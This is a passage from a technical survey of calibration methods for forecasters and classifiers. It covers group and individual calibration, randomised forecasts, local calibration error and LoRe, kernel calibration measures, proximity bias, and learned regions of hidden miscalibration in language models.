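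Forecasters trained with a smaller α were almost always better calibrated on both the worst group overall and the worst describable group, but their forecasts were less sharp. Recalibrating afterwards with isotonic regression, which fits a monotone correction, improved average calibration but did little for the worst groups. Some of the worst describable groups were defined by racial composition or the percentage of immigrants, and a developer might well want to protect such groups.

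The paper proves that if the calibration error on individual inputs is at most ε for all but a share δ of them, then the error in any group that makes up a share δ′ > δ of the inputs is at most ε + δ/δ′. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a group with 20% of the inputs has an error of at most 0.10. To get the same bound for a user who contributes a thousandth of the inputs, the forecaster would have to keep the error at or below 0.05 on all but 1 in 20,000 inputs.

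Later work has also used the group criterion separately from the training method. *Beyond Pinball Loss* (2020) measures calibration within sufficiently large subsets of a finite dataset, as a proxy for calibration in every large group.

The second experiment simulates a bank that forecasts each applicant's creditworthiness. Approving a qualified customer earns the bank 1, approving an unqualified one costs it 3, and rejecting a customer earns 0. The bank therefore approves when its forecast gives at most a 25% chance that the customer's score is below the qualifying threshold. A deterministic forecaster can be calibrated on average and still overrate certain customers every time. If only those customers apply, the bank loses 3 on each.

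Individual calibration limits this loss. An unqualified customer's true score is below the threshold, so the bank approves only if that score is at or below the forecast's 25th percentile, which happens in at most 25% of draws. Zhao and colleagues state that the fraction of unqualified approvals is then at most 25%, whichever customers apply. This limit holds for unqualified approvals as a share of all applications. Their share of approvals can be higher, and if only unqualified people apply, every approval is a mistake and the bank can lose up to 0.75 per application. An applicant who can try again with a fresh draw may have a higher chance of approval, since four attempts at 25% each give a 68% chance of at least one approval.

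In the simulation, the individually calibrated forecasters earned the bank less than standard ones when customers applied at random, because average calibration was already enough. When customers applied rationally and took advantage of the bank's errors, the individually calibrated forecasters did much better, and fewer unqualified customers applied. The bank benefits on average over many decisions, but this doesn't help a qualified customer whom it rejects after an unlucky draw.

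### What happens when a user asks twice

An individually calibrated forecaster could give a user who asks about the burglary rate twice "44 to 77" the first time and "11 to 44" the second. A user planning for next year cannot act on both forecasts.

She might reasonably average them. In the example, the average over all draws is a normal distribution with centre 40 and standard deviation 14.1. This average is deterministic, and 40 is always at its median, so the calibration error is back at 0.25. Its 90% interval, from 17 to 63, contains the outcome every time instead of 90% of the time. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) proves more generally that averaging calibrated forecasts that sometimes differ produces a forecast that is too spread out.

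The averaged forecast is still more useful to her, because it is centred on the true value every time. If she knew r, she could work out the centre of 40 from a single forecast. The calibration guarantee also depends on people not choosing their questions or actions based on the draw. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) note a similar limit for adversarial sequences in *Faster online calibration without randomization*: randomisation fails if the adversary can see it.

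A developer could stop the answers from changing by drawing r once for each question and storing it. The forecaster would then be deterministic, so the impossibility result would apply again, but it could still be calibrated within groups. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) converts a randomised predictor into a deterministic one by dividing the inputs into cells and drawing one random number per cell, which fixes the prediction for every input in that cell. If the cells are small enough, high and low draws largely cancel within each of a finite list of groups, so the calibration tests for those groups give nearly the same results. A single question has only one draw, so there are no other draws to cancel it out.

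### Why it fails for right-or-wrong answers

Zhao and colleagues leave classification to future work because a discrete outcome has no natural percentile. A standard method assigns one at random. If the confidence is 0.7, a right answer gets a random percentile between 0 and 0.7, and a wrong answer gets one between 0.7 and 1. Gneiting and Ranjan, who use this method, prove that the percentiles are uniformly distributed exactly when the forecaster has population calibration.

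Their theorem rules out randomised confidence on a single question. Suppose an answer has probability π of being right, and the forecaster draws its confidence at random. The draw is independent of whether the answer is right, so the accuracy is π at every confidence the forecaster might give. Calibration requires accuracy to equal confidence, so the forecaster must always output π.

Quantities are different because the percentile condition pools all the draws, so a forecast that is too high can offset one that is too low. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, distinguish this condition from auto-calibration, which requires outcomes to follow the forecast distribution among cases with the same forecast. The burglary forecaster is not auto-calibrated, because whenever its forecast is centred at 53, the outcome is at the 10th percentile. For yes-or-no outcomes, the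 two conditions coincide.

The same forecasts do badly on the yes-or-no question of whether the neighbourhood will have more than 45 burglaries. It never does, but the forecaster puts the probability at 0.94 when r = 0.02 and 0.31 when r = 0.5. The average over all draws is 0.36.

A randomised confidence can be right on average. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a forecaster could set its confidence to 1 with probability 0.7 and to 0 otherwise. The average confidence is then 0.7, but answers given a confidence of 1 are still right only 70% of the time. Resin and colleagues call this weaker property of being right on average "marginal calibration", and show that forecasts built from random samples of possible outcomes can have it without being auto-calibrated. On questions the model always gets right, a confidence can be marginally calibrated only if it is always 1.

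Randomising the confidence for a fixed answer also worsens the expected Brier score, raising it by the variance of the confidence. If the answer has an 80% chance of being right and the confidence is 0.6 or 1 with equal probability, the expected score is 0.20, compared with 0.16 for a constant confidence of 0.8. A language model that samples its stated confidence can produce this kind of variation unintentionally. In that case, averaging several stated confidences for the same answer reduces the variation.

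Zhao and Ermon (2020), in *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions*, therefore take another approach to yes-or-no outcomes, insuring each user against a wrong probability. In their example, Alice gains $10 if a product works and loses $2 if it does not. The forecaster gives it a 50% chance of working, so she expects to gain $4. She makes a bet with the forecaster, paying $6 if the product works and receiving $6 if it does not. She then gains $4 either way, even if the forecast was wrong.

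If the true chance is 10%, the forecaster loses $4.80 on this bet on average. But it serves many users, and Zhao and Ermon give an algorithm that adjusts its forecasts based on past wins and losses. With this algorithm, its average loss approaches zero over time, even when some users try to exploit it. In simulations with real flight-delay data, an airline that offered such bets increased its revenue and the total benefit to itself and its passengers.

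The insurance can also cost Alice money. If the product really had a 90% chance of working, she would gain $8.80 on average without the bet, but she still gets only $4 with it. A chat user would also have to put a price on a wrong answer, and the developer would have to find out whether the answer was right before settling the bet.

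## Local calibration: averaging over similar inputs

Randomising the confidence does not help with right-or-wrong answers, so the developer still has to rely on graded answers to other questions. Among answers given at the same confidence, local calibration gives more weight to those for inputs similar to the one being assessed. The resulting average is more relevant to that input, but it reflects the model's accuracy there only if accuracy changes little across similar inputs.

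### The local calibration error and LoRe

Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2021), in *Local Calibration*, define the local calibration error (LCE) of a model at an input x as

LCE(x) = | Σ k(x, xᵢ) · (Cᵢ − Yᵢ) | / Σ k(x, xᵢ).

Both sums run over the graded answers in the same confidence bin as x. Cᵢ is the confidence of answer i, and Yᵢ is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if not. Luo and colleagues use 15 equal-width bins on most of their data, so the formula compares an answer at 0.8 only with others at about the same confidence.

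The kernel k(x, xᵢ) is the weight of each graded answer, and it is larger for inputs that resemble x. Luo and colleagues use

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₁ / (dγ)).

The feature map φ turns each input into a list of d numbers, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between two lists. Dividing by d gives the average difference. The bandwidth γ sets how quickly the weight falls as this difference grows. With γ = 0.2, an input whose average difference is 0.2 has a weight of 0.37, and one whose average difference is 0.6 has a weight of 0.05.

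Suppose a model gives a new answer a confidence of 0.8, and the bin contains four graded answers, also with a confidence of 0.8:

| Weight | Outcome | Confidence minus outcome | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | right | −0.2 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | wrong | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | right | −0.2 | −0.02 |

The weighted gaps add up to 1.08 and the weights to 2.1, so the LCE is 1.08/2.1 = 0.51. The model appears badly overconfident on inputs like this one.

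Luo and colleagues also propose local recalibration (LoRe), which replaces the confidence with the weighted accuracy of the neighbours. In the example, the right answers have a total weight of 0.6, so the new confidence is 0.6/2.1 = 0.29. LoRe is a local version of histogram binning, a standard method that replaces every confidence in a bin with the bin's accuracy.

### How far "similar" should reach

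The bandwidth matters a great deal. If the weights above come from γ = 0.2, other bandwidths give the following results for the same four answers:

| Bandwidth | Weights | Effective number of neighbours | LCE | LoRe confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 1, 0.71, 0.71, 0.32 | 3.6 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
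| very large | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4.0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

With a very wide kernel, every answer in the bin counts equally and the LCE is the bin's ordinary calibration gap. Luo and colleagues prove that the largest LCE over all inputs, the MLCE, then becomes the maximum calibration error (MCE), the gap in the worst bin. With a very narrow kernel, only the nearest graded answer counts, and LoRe sets the confidence to 0 or 1 depending on whether that answer was right. If x is one of the graded inputs, the LCE is then the gap between its own confidence and outcome. For an image classifier tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the MLCE was 1 at small bandwidths because some confident answers were wrong. Luo and colleagues plotted the MLCE and chose bandwidths between the two extremes, 0.2 or 0.4 depending on the features.

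*Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (Barbera, Perini and colleagues, 2025) defines the effective number of neighbours as 1/Σwᵢ², where the weights wᵢ are rescaled to add up to 1. The paper also extends the LCE to the probabilities of all possible labels and bounds this extended LCE by three terms: the model's local miscalibration, sampling error, which shrinks as the effective number of neighbours grows, and bias, which grows when distant neighbours have large weights. A narrower kernel lowers the bias but raises the sampling error.

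With 2.9 effective neighbours, sampling error is large. Even if each of the four answers had an 80% chance of being right, their weighted accuracy would be 0.29 or lower about 7% of the time. A developer who applied LoRe here might replace a good confidence estimate with a much worse one.

Local calibration doesn't avoid the impossibility results either. Under the fixed process, where a model always gets the same 70% of questions right and there is no pattern to which ones, any neighbourhood with many graded answers has an accuracy close to 70%. A constant confidence of 0.7 therefore has an LCE near zero, even though it is wrong for every question. Luo and colleagues describe the LCE as a way to estimate the reliability of individual predictions, but this only works if the model's accuracy varies smoothly.

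### Kernels that compare only confidences

Several earlier measures also use kernels but ignore the inputs. Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues (2018), in *Trainable Calibration Measures For Neural Networks From Kernel Mean Embeddings*, propose the maximum mean calibration error (MMCE). For m graded answers, its square is

(1/m²) Σ (Yᵢ − Cᵢ)(Yⱼ − Cⱼ) · exp(−|Cᵢ − Cⱼ| / 0.4),

summed over all pairs of answers. A pair adds to the total if both answers err in the same direction, and the kernel gives more weight to pairs with similar confidences. With unlimited data, the MMCE is zero exactly when the model has population calibration.

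The MMCE replaces the sharp boundaries between confidence bins with gradual weights, so a developer can reduce it by gradient descent during training. Kumar and colleagues found that training this way lowered calibration error while preserving many highly confident predictions. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, their model made 72% of its predictions with a confidence of about 99.7%, compared with 40% after temperature scaling.

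*Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah, 2019) generalises the MMCE to a kernel calibration error, which compares whole lists of predicted probabilities. For a model that assigns probabilities to four tumour grades, the kernel can distinguish a forecast of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% from one of 50%, 10%, 10% and 30%, although both have the same top confidence. The paper also derives unbiased estimates of the squared calibration error and tests for whether an observed error could be due to chance. *Calibration by Distribution Matching* (Marx, Zalouk and Ermon, 2023) brings several forms of calibration for classification and regression into one family of kernel measures.

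The difference between the MMCE and the LCE matters when a model's errors depend on the subject. The earlier user's answers at 0.8 confidence are 95% right on cooking and 65% right on tenancy law. The MMCE for this user is zero, because its kernel treats a recipe and a question about an eviction notice as identical, so the errors cancel. The LCE is 0.15 on both subjects if its feature map separates them and the bandwidth is narrow enough.

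### How many graded answers a neighbourhood needs

Luo and colleagues prove that a sample of order d/(α⁴ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors, is enough to estimate the LCE at every input to within ε with high probability. Here α is a lower bound on the average kernel weight at any input, counting answers outside the confidence bin as zero, so the most isolated input determines the sample size. A wider kernel raises α, which reduces the number of answers needed.

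For α = 0.01, d = 3 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 30 billion graded answers. That is enough, but probably far more than any one question needs. If an average weight of 0.01 meant that 1% of the answers counted fully and the rest not at all, 10,000 graded answers would include 100 near the question, and the standard error of their accuracy would be at most 0.05.

The sample size usually grows faster than in proportion to d, because α tends to shrink as d grows. Suppose the features are spread evenly over a cube, and a neighbourhood covers half the range of each feature. The neighbourhood then contains half of all inputs if d = 1, about one in a thousand if d = 10, and about one in 10¹⁵ if d = 50.

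The theorem also concerns only the average over a neighbourhood. To learn the probability for the question itself, a developer has to make the neighbourhood small enough for its average to be close to that probability. Suppose this probability changes by at most h between two inputs at distance h. Then:

1. Averaging over neighbours within distance h introduces a bias of up to h.
2. About n·h^d of the n graded answers lie within that distance, so the sampling error is about 1/√(n·h^d).
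3. The two errors are equal when h = n^(−1/(d+2)), and the total error is then of the same order.

Liu and colleagues prove this rate, up to logarithmic factors, for percentiles of a regression model's errors. Their matching lower bound adapts an older one for estimating averages. The probability of a right answer is an average of zeros and ones, so the same rate applies to confidence. Without any smoothness, they show, convergence can be arbitrarily slow. Leaving constants aside, the rate implies these sample sizes:

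| Number of features, d | Answers for an error of 0.1 | Answers for an error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 3.2 million |
| 10 | 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 50 | 10⁵² | 5 × 10⁶⁷ |

Smoothness therefore makes individual calibration possible in principle but helps little in practice once there are more than a few features. Neural networks typically turn text or images into hundreds or thousands of features.

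If accuracy changes only half as fast between inputs, the required number of answers falls by a factor of 2^d, or about a thousand for d = 10. The developer can also reduce the data needed by compressing the features. Liu and colleagues show that if a summary with d₀ features contains everything in the input that is relevant to the model's error, the convergence rate depends on d₀ instead of d. Such a summary with three features would cut the required number of answers from a trillion to 100,000. If the summary leaves out something relevant, the method can still achieve calibration among inputs that share a summary, but not for each input.

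Compression worked well in Liu and colleagues' experiments on medical spending, and they report no sign of the dimension problem. On one of three survey datasets, their method had an average calibration error of 0.009, compared with 0.05 for a standard conformal method. In the worst-calibrated subgroups, the errors were 0.04 and 0.079, respectively. These figures are averages over many people, so they don't show whether the forecast was right for any one person.

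### Results on images and tables

Luo and colleagues tested local calibration on image classifiers and small networks for tabular data. These models choose from a fixed list of labels, so the results are evidence about the method rather than about current chat models.

Their main example is ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet. In the confidence bin with the best overall calibration, the gap between average confidence and accuracy was only 0.0061, but the mean LCE was 0.0411, almost seven times as large. A map of the LCE over the compressed features showed that the errors were unevenly distributed. Luo and colleagues conclude that overconfident and underconfident regions cancelled out in the bin's average. In the worst-calibrated bin, the gap was 0.0746 and the mean LCE was 0.0629, so there was less cancellation.

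Some of the 0.0411 may be noise, because the LCE is an absolute value and random errors in either direction increase it. A model with no local miscalibration would still have a mean LCE of about 0.04 if every neighbourhood contained the equivalent of 100 independent answers, half of them right. The clusters on the map are better evidence for local miscalibration than the size of the mean LCE.

The fairness experiments tested whether LoRe could reduce the MCE in the worst-calibrated group without group labels. In one task, a network predicted whether a neighbourhood's crime rate was above the median, and neighbourhoods were grouped by their largest racial group. The worst group's MCE was 0.59 without recalibration, 0.52 with histogram binning and 0.35 with LoRe. Applying temperature scaling to each group separately, which requires those labels, gave 0.42. Across all four tasks, LoRe reduced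 the error by an average of 50% compared with no recalibration and 24% compared with the next best method that didn't use group labels.

An error of 0.35 is still large, though the small sample probably accounts for part of it. The crime task had 500 test neighbourhoods, divided into five groups and five confidence bins, for an average of 20 in each cell. Even a perfectly calibrated cell of 20 predictions at 0.8 confidence has a standard error of 0.09, and the measure is the error of the worst cell.

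The MLCE also tracked the worst group's error much better than the ECE did. Across tasks and feature types, the MLCE's correlation with that error was between 0.57 and 0.80, while the ECE's was between −0.20 and 0.10. A developer without group labels could therefore use a high MLCE as a warning that some group's error may be high.

In the decision experiment, a classifier could answer "unsure" for a small penalty u instead of risking a larger penalty w for a wrong answer. Answering with confidence C has an expected penalty of (1 − C)·w, so answering is better when C is above 1 − u/w. If w is ten times u, the threshold is 0.9. LoRe achieved the highest reward on ImageNet over a wide range of penalty ratios. It also had the lowest ECE, at 0.007 compared with 0.037 before recalibration, but its Brier score was almost the same as the other methods' scores.

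### Who decides what counts as similar

The developer chooses the features, how to compress them, and the bandwidth, and each choice affects which answers determine a user's confidence. In the earlier example of a toddler's paracetamol dose, questions about adult doses are close neighbours only if the feature map is based on wording. A map based on medical risk might place questions about other children's medicines closer. If the model is 95% accurate on adult doses and 60% accurate on children's medicines, LoRe could give the parent a confidence near either figure, depending on the map. The user has no say in which map the developer uses and usually cannot see it.

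Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the LCE is only as good as its feature space. To check whether LoRe's results depended on using the same features for recalibration and testing, they recalibrated with features from one image network, AlexNet, and measured the error with features from another. LoRe still had the lowest MLCE over a wide range of bandwidths. This is reassuring for photographs, but the two networks may miss the same differences between images.

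Later methods, including some for language models, learn the similarity from data. *Taking a Step Back with KCal* (2022) trains a feature space for the kernel and calculates class probabilities from graded examples in that space. Barbera and colleagues train a small network, LoCal Nets, to produce both new features and new probabilities that match the local frequencies. On CIFAR-10, LoCal Nets had an average LCE of 0.0079, compared with 0.0086 for the closest competitor. The gain in the worst neighbourhood disappeared when data were scarce. On CIFAR-100, which has at most 600 images per class, the MLCE was 0.702 for LoCal Nets and 0.703 for Platt scaling, a simple method with few parameters.

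None of these kernels takes the user into account unless the developer adds user information to the features. Luo and colleagues note that a kernel with weight 1 inside a named group and 0 outside it turns LoRe into ordinary group recalibration. If each group were a single user, LoRe would aim to calibrate confidence for each user, but it could learn only from that user's graded answers.

### Users whose questions have few neighbours

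A user's questions may have no close neighbours in the graded data if they are about something unusual, such as software written in a rarely used programming language. LoRe can then produce an extreme confidence from almost no evidence, because it divides by the total weight, however small. Suppose the three nearest graded answers have weights of 0.02, 0.002 and 0.001, and only the first is right. LoRe sets the confidence to 0.02/0.023 = 0.87, based almost entirely on one distant answer. A developer could use the bin's overall accuracy instead when the total weight is low, but that would give the user only population calibration.

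Models also tend to be more overconfident on inputs in sparse regions. Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, call this proximity bias. They measured an input's proximity by its average distance to its ten nearest neighbours in a held-out dataset, and compared inputs in dense and sparse regions to which a model had given similar confidence. If proximity made no difference, accuracy would be the same in both groups.

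Xiong and colleagues ran this comparison on 504 publicly available ImageNet models. More than 80% showed a statistically significant difference in accuracy, and 72% still did after correction for the number of tests. The bias was generally larger in transformers, the type of network behind current language models, than in older convolutional networks. Temperature scaling barely reduced it. Overfitting is a likely cause, because the gap between training and validation accuracy was 31.67% for inputs in sparse regions and 0.6% for those in dense ones.

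The usual calibration measures can miss this bias entirely. In Xiong and colleagues' example, half of the inputs lie in a sparse region where the model is right 50% of the time, and half in a dense region where it is right 90% of the time. If the model gives every input a confidence of 0.7, its ECE is 0. Their proximity-informed ECE (PIECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy separately at each level of proximity, is 0.2.

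The paper's correction, ProCal, uses both confidence and proximity. One version sorts graded answers into cells by these two values and shifts each confidence by half the gap between the cell's accuracy and its average confidence. In the example, this lowers the confidence in the sparse region from 0.7 to 0.6, although the accuracy there is 0.5. Moving only halfway limits the error when a cell has too few answers to measure its accuracy reliably. A second version estimates how often each combination of confidence and proximity occurs among right and wrong answers, and computes the new confidence from these densities.

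ProCal also helped on text. Xiong and colleagues tested RoBERTa, an older language model, on classifying Yahoo Answers questions by topic. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.046 to 0.005 but left a PIECE of 0.022, and adding ProCal lowered the PIECE to 0.013. The gains were smaller when they fitted the correction on some kinds of text and tested it on others. In a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, ProCal lowered the PIECE from 0.030 to 0.028 when added to temperature scaling, but raised it from 0.025 to 0.026 when added to isotonic regression.

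ProCal needs far less data than LoRe because it works with two numbers, confidence and proximity, however many features the inputs have. But it groups all isolated inputs together. Questions about a rare disease and questions about an obscure programming language get the same correction, even if the model is much less accurate on one than the other. Barbera and colleagues similarly argue that proximity describes how dense the data are around an input but not where the input lies.

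Sparse data do not always lead to overconfidence. *Does System One Transfer?* (2026) compares a model called Jev on Indonesian and on Indonesia's regional languages, with tasks including sentiment classification. Contrary to the study's prediction, Jev's ECE was lower on the regional languages, by 0.036 on one sentiment dataset and by 0.020 on another. Its confidence fell roughly in line with its accuracy. However, its confidence separated right from wrong answers less well, so withholding low-confidence answers removed fewer errors per answer withheld. A speaker of a regional language could trust Jev's confidence on average, but would get less help from it in deciding which answers to check.

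## Regions of hidden over- and underconfidence in language models

The local calibration error (LCE) depends on a similarity measure that the developer picks before seeing any of the model's errors. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) instead learn the similarity from the errors. They train a network to place questions close together if the model is overconfident on all of them or underconfident on all of them. For many of the language models they tested, this revealed large groups of questions on which the model was much worse calibrated than it was on average.

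### The miscalibration field

The miscalibration field is the true probability π(x) that the answer to question x is right, minus the model's confidence C(x):

δ(x) = π(x) − C(x).

A negative value means the model is overconfident at x, and a positive value means it is underconfident. In the earlier example, the user's answers at 0.8 confidence are 95% right on cooking and 65% right on tenancy law, so the field averages +0.15 on cooking and −0.15 on tenancy law.

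Nobody can observe the field directly, because a graded answer is simply right or wrong. What an evaluator can observe is the residual Yᵢ − Cᵢ, which at 0.8 confidence is 0.2 for a right answer and −0.8 for a wrong one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar estimate the field by averaging the residuals of nearby questions:

δ̂(x) = Σ k(x, xᵢ) · (Yᵢ − Cᵢ) / Σ k(x, xᵢ), with k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²).

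Here σ is the bandwidth, and φ is a small neural network that maps the language model's internal state after it reads a question to 128 numbers. These numbers determine how close two questions are. Unlike the LCE, the estimate is signed and does not sort answers into confidence bins.

Training makes the average of δ̂(xᵢ)² as large as possible. If φ mixes overconfident and underconfident questions, their residuals cancel and the estimates are close to zero. If φ separates them, the estimates are large. But φ can also cheat by moving every question away from all the others. For the user above, with half of the answers on each subject, the three cases compare as follows:

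| Neighbourhoods | Estimates of the field | Average square |
|---|---|---|
| Both subjects together | 0 | 0 |
| Each subject separate | +0.15 and −0.15 | 0.0225 |
| Each answer on its own | +0.2 and −0.8 | 0.16 |

Isolating every answer scores seven times as much as finding the two subjects, although it only memorises which answers were right. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore add a penalty based on each question's neighbourhood mass mᵢ, the sum of the kernel weights around it. An isolated question has a mass of 1, from its own weight. Training minimises

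−(average of δ̂(xᵢ)²) + λ · (average of max(0, 20 − mᵢ)²).

With λ = 0.001, complete isolation costs 0.001 × 19² = 0.36, which is more than the 0.16 it gains.

The mass also limits the noise in each estimate. For a fixed φ, the standard error is at most 0.5/√m, or 0.11 for a mass m of 20. During training, the mass counts only neighbours in a batch of 1,024 questions. The final estimates use neighbours from up to 20,000 training questions, so a neighbourhood of the same relative size has a mass of about 390 and a standard error of at most 0.025.

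This bound covers only the noise in the average. It does not guarantee that φ finds the real regions, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call such a guarantee an open theoretical problem. The impossibility results still apply, so if nothing about a question helps predict whether the model answers it correctly, no φ learned from graded answers will help with new questions.

### Tests on fields that the experimenters chose

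In simulated data, the true field is known. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar generated 10,000 points in three clusters in a plane. They shifted the log-odds of the true probability (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) by −1, 0 or +1 relative to the confidence, depending on the cluster. At a confidence of 70%, the true probabilities are 46%, 70% and 86%. If the clusters are equally common at that confidence, overall accuracy is about 68%, so the model looks almost calibrated.

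The method received only the points, the confidences and the outcomes. On held-out points, its estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true field. It also recovered fields that alternated smoothly between over- and underconfidence across the plane, and its accuracy dropped mostly where the field was both weak and quick to alternate. A network trained to predict residuals directly failed on the fastest-alternating fields even when the miscalibration was strong.

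The bandwidth and λ need tuning, but with real data the true field is unknown. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore choose the values that give the lowest Brier score on validation data after adding δ̂(x) to each confidence. In the simulations, the median loss in correlation was 0.008 compared with the best available setting, but the loss reached 0.56 in one case with weak miscalibration. These tests show that the method can work, but they don't establish that it works on text, because real questions vary in far more ways than points in a plane.

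### Twelve models on four benchmarks

The main study used twelve base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained as chat assistants. They came from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families and had between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Three of the four benchmarks contain multiple-choice questions. MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro cover many academic subjects, and MedMCQA covers medicine. A model's confidence was the probability it assigned to its preferred answer letter. In the fourth benchmark, HH-RLHF, the model had to predict which of two responses a human rater preferred.

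For each of the 48 model-benchmark pairs, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar learned the field on 80% of the data and tested it on a held-out 10%. They called a question overconfident if δ̂ was below −0.05 and underconfident if above 0.05. They then measured calibration in each region with the smooth ECE, which averages over nearby confidences instead of using bins, and compared the worse region with the whole test set.

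In 18 of the 48 pairs, the worse region's error exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report that this region held 41% of the test questions on average in those pairs. That figure doesn't match the sizes they list for the individual pairs, which average about 26% and range from under 1% to 48%. Either way, the regions are usually too large to dismiss as a few odd questions. In 13 pairs, however, the worse region's error was within 0.005 of the overall error, so not every pair has a hidden region.

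Seven of the 18 pairs come from HH-RLHF, where "overconfident" has an unusual meaning because confidence is the probability that the rater prefers the *first* response. If a model is too sure of all its verdicts, its confidence might be 0.9 where the true probability is 0.7, and 0.1 where it is 0.3. The field is then −0.2 for the first kind of question and +0.2 for the second, although the model makes the same mistake on both. The comparison of smooth ECEs mostly avoids this problem, because the overall figure also treats confidences of 0.9 and 0.1 separately. The signs of the regions are easier to interpret on the other three benchmarks.

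The regions also don't follow subjects closely. On MMLU-Pro, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mapped the learned representation for Qwen3-8B and found questions from different subjects mixed together within each region. A developer who checked calibration subject by subject could therefore miss much of the over- and underconfidence.

### Whether the regions are real

A search for badly calibrated regions will tend to find some even in noise. To measure this effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the training and validation labels, repeated the whole search 20 times, and evaluated the resulting regions on the real test labels. They did this for six pairs in which they had already found moderate or strong variation:

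| Benchmark and model | Excess error, real labels | Excess error, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Ministral-3-14B | 0.117 | 0.000 |
| HH-RLHF, Ministral-3-3B | 0.049 | 0.000 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.083 | 0.040 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3-8B | 0.135 | 0.063 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.124 | 0.025 |
| MedMCQA, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.084 | 0.000 |

The real labels gave a larger excess in every case, which is good evidence that the regions in these six models are real. But for Qwen3-8B, the shuffled labels also produced an excess above 0.06, the threshold used for the count of 18. That excess was nearly the same in all 20 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.007. This suggests something more systematic than random fluctuations, which is how Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain the variation in the shuffled fields.

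One likely cause is that shuffling the labels removes their relation to confidence. On HH-RLHF, where about half of the labels are 1, shuffled residuals average −0.4 at a confidence of 0.9 and +0.4 at 0.1. The search can then simply separate high confidences from low ones. If so, part of the excess for Qwen3-8B reflects a difference between confidence levels, which an ordinary reliability diagram would also show.

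The results were fairly stable when the search started from different random seeds, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.98 between the resulting fields. The fields agreed on the sign for 79% to 91% of questions. For the rest, changing the seed changed whether the model counted as overconfident or underconfident, though many of these questions may have a field close to zero.

Learning the representation also made a difference. When Kobalczyk and van der Schaar averaged residuals over neighbours in the language model's original internal representation, they mostly found general overconfidence. The worse region had a higher error than the whole test set in 58% of pairs with the original representation, compared with 80% with the learned one.

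In several model families, the field varied more in larger models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that larger models may improve unevenly across domains. Results with shuffled labels support the trend for Ministral but cast doubt on it for Qwen. On HH-RLHF, the field's standard deviation rose from 0.126 in the smallest Ministral model to 0.173 in the largest, while the value with shuffled labels fell. For Qwen, it rose from 0.154 to 0.199, but the value with shuffled labels rose even more, from 0.092 to 0.174. The trend is weak evidence about today's largest models because each family had only three sizes, none above 14 billion parameters.

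### Correcting the confidence region by region

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression adjust each confidence based only on its original value. In the simulated clusters, either method therefore gives the same number to all answers at 0.7, whether their true probability is 46% or 86%. A correction that uses the field can give them different values. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar multiply the confidence by 1 − tanh(α|δ̂|) where the field is negative, and multiply its distance from 1 by the same factor where the field is positive. This keeps the result between 0 and 1. They choose α using validation data. With α = 1 and a field of −0.2, a confidence of 0.8 becomes 0.64.

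Averaged over the twelve models, temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration on the whole test set, but less consistently within the regions. They often worsened calibration on questions where it had been good. The local correction lowered the error in both the overconfident and the underconfident regions without this side effect. Its advantage over isotonic regression in the worst region was largest where the field varied most. The comparison somewhat favours the local method, because the same field defines the regions and corrects the confidence within them.

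A simpler approach had much less success on text. *Clustered Calibration* (Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport, 2025) divides inputs into a few clusters based on a model's learned representation, without using its calibration errors. It then fits one recalibration function for all inputs and one for each cluster, with a penalty that keeps the cluster functions close to the common one. For a new input, it averages the cluster functions' outputs, giving closer clusters more weight.

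Lavi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, adding cluster information can never worsen the best achievable Brier score. With limited data, the gains were small. On six tabular datasets, including stroke prediction and credit default, clustering improved log-loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome) by 0.49% over the best common function, with improvements in all 36 combinations of dataset and model size. On these datasets, LoRe, Luo and colleagues' local recalibration method, did worse than a common function, with an average log-loss of 0.326 compared with 0.300 for Platt scaling.

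On film reviews classified by DistilBERT, a small language model, the best clustered method had a log-loss of 0.324. Methods that ignored the text and fitted a separate correction in each confidence bin had a lower log-loss, 0.300. Accuracy at a given confidence was almost the same in every cluster, so the cluster functions had little to correct. Lavi and colleagues suggest that the clusters reflected what the reviews were about, and call for clustering that takes calibration into account. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's training objective does something close to this, and their results were weaker with the original representation, which also suggests that taking calibration into account helps. However, the two studies used different models and tasks, so the learned representation may not explain the whole difference between their results.

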